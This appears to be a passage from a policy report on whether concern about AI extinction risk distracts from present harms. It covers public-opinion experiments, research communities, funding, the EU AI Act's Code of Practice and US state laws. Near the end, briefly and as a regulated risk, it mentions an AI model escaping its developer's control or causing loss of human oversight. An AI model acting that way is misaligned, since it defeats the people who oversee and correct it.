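
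### What the experiments could not measure

Participants saw five headlines in a single sitting, which is very different from following the news for months. They could also give every risk a high score, whereas a minister with one slot in the parliamentary timetable has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but their article focuses on the three ratings. It also reports the effect in only one direction, and a commenter on LessWrong noted that worry about present harms might still reduce worry about extinction.

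A larger limitation is that the experiments measured what people said about their worries, not ministry budgets, committee agendas or who received an invitation. A government can neglect benefit claimants even if no voter cares less about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

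Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, used to make the distraction argument and has since said he was wrong. In remarks quoted in the LessWrong post, he says he thinks distraction has not happened in individual opinion or among the coalitions that lobby on policy. He argues that the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their general unwillingness to cooperate. His judgement is informed and carries some weight because it goes against his earlier view, but nobody has tested it as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi tested public opinion.

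### Which messages move people

Campaigners have practical reasons to find out which risks the public will act on. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They work in advocacy and campaigning at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and were looking for a way to win public support for government action to reduce catastrophic risks.

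The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message therefore appeared about three times per person, and its score depended on how often people preferred it to the others.

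Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth of six. The scores are relative, so a low one does not mean that people dismissed the risk. Each theme was also tested with only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, and a better message about extinction might have raised that theme's score. Picking a message in a survey also takes almost no effort, unlike writing to a representative.

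If messages about extinction move people least, they are unlikely to have drawn much public support away from other causes. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to get rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, which is close to the opposite of distraction. They give the example of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Public anger over these deaths could lead to testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help with more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots. People who care mainly about teenagers might be content with that, so the alliance could break up after its first success.

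### What the public put first in 2026

A year later, many more Americans seemed ready to take the extreme risks seriously. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in September, found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. But pollsters word the question differently, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from before their study in which about 60% were already worried about losing control of AI, so these figures do not prove that opinion has shifted.

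Concern about extinction has not displaced concern about work. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the same two priorities. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Because respondents could call everything important, the poll cannot show which priorities they would give up.

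In polls that compare risks, people rank other concerns above extinction. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac, said Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (August 2026) described a survey in which job replacement was the main fear. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (October 2026) reported on a Chapman University survey in which people feared AI's effects on politics or the economy more than climate change or running short of money.

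Fear for jobs can be about future capabilities as well as present harms. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. His worry is about what AI will be able to do, and he would bear the loss personally. Hoes and Gilardi counted job losses among the immediate risks, so some of the concern they classify as being about the present may be about the near future.

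### News coverage and search interest

There is much less evidence about the media. Hoes and Gilardi cite research finding that alarmist British headlines about AI often raised existential themes, but this does not show that editors dropped other stories to make room. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI, describes work by Gilardi and others that sorts AI news into four narratives: existential risk, enthusiasm for faster development, immediate social risks, and a balance of risks. The balanced category makes it harder to test whether existential coverage displaces other coverage, since one article can discuss both deepfakes and extinction.

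Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the side worried about extinction, instead used Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. For most topics, Grunewald found no effect distinguishable from zero. The calculation assumes that nothing but general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is not accurate. Searches measure what readers look for, which may differ from what editors choose to print.

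### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. This left 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two. Safety research has evidently not swamped ethics research at these conferences, although two of the twelve specialise in ethics.

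They then linked authors who had written papers together. Their headline figure is that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, but this seems to leave out everyone with a mixed record, who made up about half of the authors. They also report that 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and 68.2% of ethics specialists' were with other ethics specialists. For every collaboration between the two fields, those percentages imply about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, and 4.9 out of 5.9 is 83.1%. Among the specialists the separation is real, since choosing partners at random would have kept only about half of collaborations within one field.

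Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of this dependence seems to come from a pattern common to research in general, in which a few people write papers with many others.

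The two communities can both grow at once, so their separation is not evidence that one crowds out the other. To test for crowding out, someone would have to follow researchers over time and see whether people who would have studied bias moved to extinction risk, or whether one field drew new students who would have chosen the other. Roytburg and Miller did not do this.

"Safety" is also a poor label for work on extinction. An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), searched two large research databases, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers. It sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which make systems fail today. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and only some of those papers discussed existential risk directly.

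The search terms made that result more likely because they included "robust", a word that engineers use for ordinary reliability. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the writing on extinction appears, and its search ended on 1 November 2023, too early to capture how researchers responded to that year's warnings. The review does show that it would be a mistake to count every safety paper as effort taken away from present harms.

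### Would separate researchers mean separate advisers?

The split could affect policy if officials find experts by asking researchers they know, who then suggest people they have worked with. Suppose an official starts with a safety specialist and follows three referrals in a row, with each person naming a specialist at random from among their co-authors. If 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations stay within safety, the chance of meeting no ethics specialist is 0.735³, or about 40%. An official who starts in ethics would miss safety specialists about 32% of the time.

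Roytburg and Miller believe that something like this happens and that each community gives policymakers an incomplete picture, but they did not test the idea. They cite the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which they say largely neglected bias and fairness, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which does not deal with long-term catastrophic risks. The first example is weak because that edition did cover bias.

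Officials can also easily avoid the problem by asking someone from each field, as the organisers of the Bletchley summit did. The organisers still left out the trade unions, and closer ties between safety and ethics researchers would probably not have changed that. A proper test would compare the witness lists of parliamentary committees, or the membership of expert panels, with co-authorship records. The data is mostly public, so the study would be fairly cheap.

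### Money

Data on funding is scarce, and what exists mostly stops in 2023. Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major supporters of AI ethics groups. Dividing each grant by the number of years it covered gives a rough comparison:

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
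| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

Both Ford grants date from August 2023, a few months after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. On 1 November, as the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over how many years they would spend it. These funders did not stop funding work on current harms in the first months after the statement.

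Three pairs of grants cannot show more than that. Foundations plan well ahead, so a change in their priorities in 2023 might not have affected their budgets until 2024 or 2025. The grants also provide no information about smaller groups that applied and were turned down. A useful dataset would cover both fields year by year and include government funding.

Crowding out also depends on where the money comes from. A donor who gives to extinction research instead of malaria nets takes nothing from AI ethics, even if total spending on extinction grows quickly. But when a public body with a fixed AI budget hires a researcher to test models for bioweapons risks, it cannot use that money to hire one to study benefits software. Crowding out, if it happens, is therefore more likely at government agencies than at private foundations.

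### Lawmakers' time

The distraction argument matters most for legislation, where there is also little systematic data. Grunewald relied mainly on Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. Buolamwini feared that extinction talk would redirect "legislative attention", but called the order "quite comprehensive". This is good evidence about only one document, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

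In the second half of 2023, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. But introducing a bill takes little of Congress's time, and a bill helps no one unless it passes. Grunewald counts the Bletchley summit as some evidence of crowding out, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, while one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. A better measure would be the number of hearings, staff and laws passed on each subject for several years before and after 2023.

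Even that would leave a disagreement over what counts as distraction. A senator who thinks extinction is a fantasy will consider every hearing on it a waste, while one who thinks it likely will consider a few hours well worth spending. Grunewald concluded that both sides should argue about the size of the risks instead, since agreeing on that would end the dispute. That seems right about the senators, but an official dividing up a committee's calendar next month cannot wait for them to agree.

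A UK House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024). It listed cyber attacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, but added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The paper itself argues that neither extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes well what AI may do in the global South. Kenya, for example, had damaging misinformation campaigns before large language models existed. A parliament in a rich country could therefore focus entirely on present harms and still spend almost no time on those in the global South.

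## The EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets priorities by both present harms and future capabilities. Most of it regulates AI systems by their use and addresses harms that were already familiar when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models by what they can do. The EU's governments and Parliament added it during negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

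### One test for uses, another for capability

An AI system is *high-risk*, regardless of the size of its model, if it serves as a safety component of certain regulated products or if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes software that screens job applicants, marks students, rates borrowers or helps decide who receives a public benefit, so a model like the one that scored Dutch families would probably qualify. The Act's preamble warns that hiring software may perpetuate "historical patterns of discrimination".

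A general-purpose model faces extra duties if it poses *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's later threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding it.

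A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the tokens (word fragments) it trains on, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. With twice as many parameters, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and fall under the Act's presumption of systemic risk, regardless of how customers used it.

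The main duties are these, in the amended text that a law firm set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

| Applies to | Article | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life |
| | 10 | Examine training data for bias and correct it |
| | 11–13 | Keep technical records and logs, and give customers instructions |
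| | 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it |
| | 15 | Reach suitable accuracy, robustness and security |
| | 26 | Tell workers, and people subject to decisions, that the system is in use |
| | 27 | For public bodies and some companies, assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |
| Models with systemic risk | 52 | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold |
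| | 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| | 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| | 55(1)(c) | Record and report serious incidents |
| | 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and its hardware from attack |

Workers and claimants can use some of the high-risk rules themselves. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation, which the Dutch parents did not get, when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. Companies owe the systemic-risk duties mainly to the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, and individuals have no comparable right. That makes sense if the harm could fall on anyone. But the definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so the Act did not limit the chapter to catastrophes. Whoever wrote the detailed rules would have to decide whether to include large-scale discrimination.

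### Writing the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks but does not list those risks. Legislators left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, traces this arrangement to a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023. By its account, the negotiators severely weakened most of the binding obligations on general-purpose models and left important safeguards for fundamental rights to the Code. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying.

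The AI Office started the drafting process in September 2024. It appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. These experts wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the international safety report, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 responses to the first draft. About 1,000 participants joined the process. Corporate Europe Observatory counts nearly 400 approved organisations, including AI companies, smaller businesses, academics and rights groups.

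The European Commission invited the companies that build the models to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, because these companies were the "main addressees" of the Code. It promised to share the minutes with all participants in the drafting. Fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, were on the reported invitation list.

Other participants could send written comments and attend large online meetings. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they could not unmute themselves or use a chat function in those meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through a polling tool and voted on each other's questions. The AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Sources told the investigators that participants never received the minutes of the company workshops.

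### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six dangers for companies to treat as systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight, leaving five. The final Code, published in July 2025, lists four, which do not include discrimination.

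| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Only if foreseeable and specific to advanced capabilities | Not listed; general reference to fundamental rights |
| Privacy and surveillance | Companies "may" add it | Companies must consider it | Only if foreseeable and specific to advanced capabilities | Not listed; general reference to fundamental rights |

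Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation that took part, described the lower tier as optional. That slightly overstated the case for the second draft, which committed companies to at least consider those risks. The second draft was also firmer than the first on privacy. The code was not substantially weakened until the third draft, in March 2025.

Google and Microsoft had asked for this change. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers they had sent to EU governments, in which both companies argued, in identical wording, for making large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk. Their requests may not have been the reason the chairs made the change.

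There was also a reasonable legal argument for it. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The criteria the chairs published with the second draft also favour sudden disasters, because they include whether harm spreads quickly, whether it is irreversible, and whether a few people can cause it on a large scale. Another criterion is whether a model's developer can assess the risk, which is difficult for bias in hiring because so much depends on how an employer uses the software.

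But the chairs had kept discrimination on the mandatory list under those same criteria, reasoning that one model could pass illegal bias to many products built on it. The Act did not change between the code's second and third drafts. Either the chairs revised their reading of it, the companies' pressure worked, or both.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the final Code a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. The first group got almost everything it wanted on the mandatory list, which covers fundamental rights only to a very limited extent, under harmful manipulation. This would matter less if the high-risk rules covered biased hiring, lending and welfare decisions. Those rules were due to start in August 2026 when the chairs moved discrimination off that list.

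### The complaints and the replies

Civil society organisations protested in an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Members of the European Parliament who had helped shape the Act also objected, and Fortune (2025) reported that they feared the EU was giving way to US companies and the Trump administration. They asked Virkkunen to reject any code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, if necessary, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

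Other complaints concerned the process. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop, but got one only after the third draft. By then, van der Geest said, officials told them that only minor changes were possible. Many groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process, and sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but other groups stayed because they feared the Code would be even weaker without them.

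The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office manage the process. One of them, Wavestone, had been helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not illegal and did not automatically create a conflict of interest, but could be a problem for democracy.

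Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim about the channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own invitation, which offered model providers workshops in addition to the general meetings. Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered the developers. That was true, but most of those stakeholders had far fewer chances to speak to the chairs.

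In the second draft, the chairs blamed some of the shortcomings on the short time between receiving comments and publishing, and said they were trying to make the process as open as possible. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they called the feedback "extremely helpful" and said it had led to substantial changes. Some civil society groups agreed that the process was inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

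The Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain therefore saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which outside groups gained a place and developers gained direct access. The developers had a further advantage, because a voluntary code is of little use if the companies it concerns refuse to sign. One civil society representative said that without the companies the Code would be "a joke". Meta and Google had both cast doubt on signing, and in the end Meta refused to sign the final version. Rights groups could only threaten to leave the process. This imbalance would have existed whatever risks the Code covered, so the companies' influence is poor evidence that a focus on future capabilities shuts out the public.

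### What applies in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that companies received the final Code only three weeks before that date, after it missed its May deadline. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. Companies that have not signed the Code must still meet Article 55, and signing it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

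Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, 2026), six days before the Annex III rules were due. The delay also covers the article that defines high-risk systems, so the right to an explanation probably has little effect until the delay ends.

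For some products the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that is exempt from the rules because another customer bought the same model in November 2027. Under the original timetable, the first sale had to come before August 2026. Frequent software updates will limit the effect, but the exemption gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

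People harmed by biased software can still rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection, which the Dutch regulator used in the childcare case. Those laws let a regulator punish harm after it has happened, whereas the high-risk rules would have required companies to look for bias before selling a system.

Some rules on present harms did not have to wait. The same omnibus bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools designed for this purpose and tools that lack adequate safeguards against such use where their makers could foresee it. EU governments added the ban to the proposal in March 2026, and it has applied since 2 December. The preamble cites the spread of "nudification" apps and the harm to women and children. Legislators could evidently act within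 nine months on a harm with recognisable victims. They were also helped because such a ban needs few technical standards and few businesses would publicly defend the apps.

### Why the high-risk rules are late

The omnibus's preamble attributes the delay to missing technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, not to concern about future AI capabilities. Standards turn legal words such as "accuracy" into tests a company can run, and a company that meets them can presume it complies with the law. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a new one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, so a company trying to comply in August 2026 would have had no finished standard to use. The rest are still in development.

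The Commission's other stated motive was competitiveness. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) links the proposal to Mario Draghi's report on the EU economy, which warned that excessive regulation put European companies at a disadvantage. The Commission estimated that its changes to the Act could save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. Delaying the high-risk rules accounted for €68 million to €204 million of that.

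Missing standards cannot be the whole explanation, because general-purpose models have none either, and the Commission has not requested any. It still let the duties for those models start on time and offered the Code, which outside experts wrote in about ten months, as a practical substitute. The Commission could have tried something similar for hiring or welfare software. In the consultation, small businesses asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law.

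A substitute would have been harder to write for the high-risk rules, though. The Code's chairs expected only a few companies to build models with systemic risk, and most of those presumably have large legal departments. The high-risk rules apply to a much wider range of companies and public bodies, in fields from policing to education. That difference and the political wish to cut costs explain the timetable better than a preference for addressing future risks does. The general-purpose rules went ahead even though US officials had also pressed the Commission over the Code and, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, wanted it to pause the Act's implementation.

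The distraction argument could still apply to staff, if work on advanced models took people away from the rest of the Act. The AI Office was organising the Code while companies waited for guidance on the high-risk rules, and in June 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on draft guidance about which systems count as high-risk. The omnibus requires the Commission to give the office enough qualified people. Staffing records could show whether work on advanced models slowed the office's other work, but the standards bodies would have been late anyway.

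### Who had a say in the delay

The Commission called for evidence on its wider digital proposals from 16 September to 14 October 2025, and published the omnibus five weeks later. Niestadt describes the consultations as quite brief. Several business representatives asked for a new timetable, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl went further in January 2026, claiming that the wider digital package was largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies.

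The Commission also did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* disputes this and calls the estimate of savings one-sided. An impact assessment would have been the natural place to compare those savings with the harm to job applicants and benefit claimants from going without the protections for another sixteen months.

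Support for a delay extended beyond large companies. The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body that includes employers, trade unions and civil society, backed tying the deadlines to the standards. The EU's data protection bodies supported the aim of fixing problems with the Act's implementation. In Parliament, 569 members voted for an amended version and 45 against, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticised the omnibus for the opposite reason to the campaigners, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU had only given itself more time.

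Critics won changes to other parts of the proposal. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that appear in Annex III but that the companies judge not to be high-risk. Civil society groups, doctors and the data protection bodies objected, and legislators kept a simplified form of registration. They also restored a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to correct bias. For the delay, legislators replaced the Commission's flexible dates, which depended on the standards, with fixed ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had proposed the same dates, although EU governments had their own reasons to want certainty.

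The Act provides for an Advisory Forum that could have given other groups a regular way to comment. According to the *AIG Newsletter* (2026) of Austria's chamber of commerce (WKO), the forum's 174 members, who come from civil society, universities and business, first met on 19 June 2026. Parliament had approved the final deal three days earlier. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026), which explains the changes to organisations of disabled people, was also published after that vote.

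The unfinished standards may now matter more to these groups than the new date. Amsterdam had to choose between competing definitions of fairness for one welfare model, and the standards could influence similar choices across the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) points out that industry has historically dominated the bodies writing the standards, and that the EU has never used such standards to apply rules on fundamental rights.

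## US state laws on discrimination and on catastrophic risk

The EU put its rules on biased software and advanced models into one Act, but American states have passed separate laws on the two subjects, which makes it easier to compare how each has fared. In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI, but replaced it before it took effect. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on catastrophic risk that year and signed a milder one in 2025. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws.

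### Colorado's duty of care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined *algorithmic discrimination* as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their age, race, disability, sex, religion, limited English or another protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, a company could break the rule unintentionally, for example if its hiring software unlawfully screened out older applicants.

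The law applied to systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers of these systems and organisations that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Organisations using the systems also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people about the system before it helped decide their case. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A company that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law.

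Organisations with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to take reasonable care and give people an explanation.

### A task force that could not agree

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations" in May 2024 because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. He urged legislators to revise the main definitions before the law took effect in February 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges*.

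That work went to a 26-member task force, which the Colorado General Assembly created through *House Bill 24-1468* (2024). About seven seats went to business and seven to unions, schools and advocacy groups. Six went to legislators and state officials, and the rest to researchers and specialists in fields such as policing and finance. One member had to come from an organisation representing people who had experienced algorithmic discrimination, and another from a disability organisation. Few AI policy bodies have reserved seats for affected communities. But these seats were for advocates, whereas Amsterdam's Participation Council included benefit recipients themselves. Task force members who were not legislators were also unpaid.

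The task force's speakers were a less balanced group than its members. According to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), companies and business associations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, gave 14 presentations. Public-interest panels had five presentations, from groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Consumer Reports.

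The task force agreed on a few minor changes. It could not agree, and made no substantive recommendations, on whether to keep the duty of care, whether to exempt small businesses, how appeals should work, or whether companies should have a chance to fix violations before the attorney general acted. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing* describes a continuing deep divide between an industry coalition and a public-interest coalition.

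### The agreement behind closed doors

Colorado legislators abandoned an attempt to rewrite the state's AI Act in spring 2025. They failed again in a special session that August and instead postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Colorado AI Act Working Group Revision 2026*. Governor Polis then chose a working group, which met in private from October. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reported that business and technology groups often took opposing sides from civil rights and labor groups. In March 2026 the working group announced a unanimous agreement. The Colorado Technology Association voted for it on the basis of "targeted revisions", according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

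The legislature adopted the framework "largely intact", according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Most of the bargaining was over before the public could comment on a bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at a Senate hearing on 5 May. Twelve supported the bill, including the ACLU, a disability coalition, the hospital association and the Colorado Technology Association. Ten wanted amendments, including two labor groups, Consumer Reports and the Chamber of Commerce. One was neutral, and nobody opposed the bill outright. The committee approved it unanimously that afternoon, and Polis signed it nine days later.

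Critics of private negotiations have a good case here, but the public task force had spent months on the same disputes without settling them. The advocates might also have fought harder if they had expected the old law to survive. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that Polis had wanted changes from the start and that the Justice Department had challenged a provision on diversity. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. The order came six weeks after the working group's deal, so it cannot have caused the deal, but it gave legislators another reason to accept it.

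### What Coloradans will get instead

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for yearly impact assessments. Under the law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, an organisation must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

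Some of the changes favor the public. The exemption for small organisations is gone. Developers and users can both be liable under existing discrimination law, in proportion to their fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. But a rejected applicant will usually have to discover and prove the discrimination herself, because no one else is required to look for it. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of one post for the work in the first year.

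### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a law on catastrophic risk, SB 1047, would also have imposed a duty of reasonable care. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent harms including mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it.

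Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. His objection is close to an argument for regulating present uses, as Colorado had just done.

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on what should come next. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group invited comments on a draft but, unlike in Colorado, no seats were reserved for unions and disability organisations. The final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency and incident reporting. Within weeks, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, revised a new bill to include these ideas,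 according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls it a "pared-back successor" to the vetoed bill. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only a few causes count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

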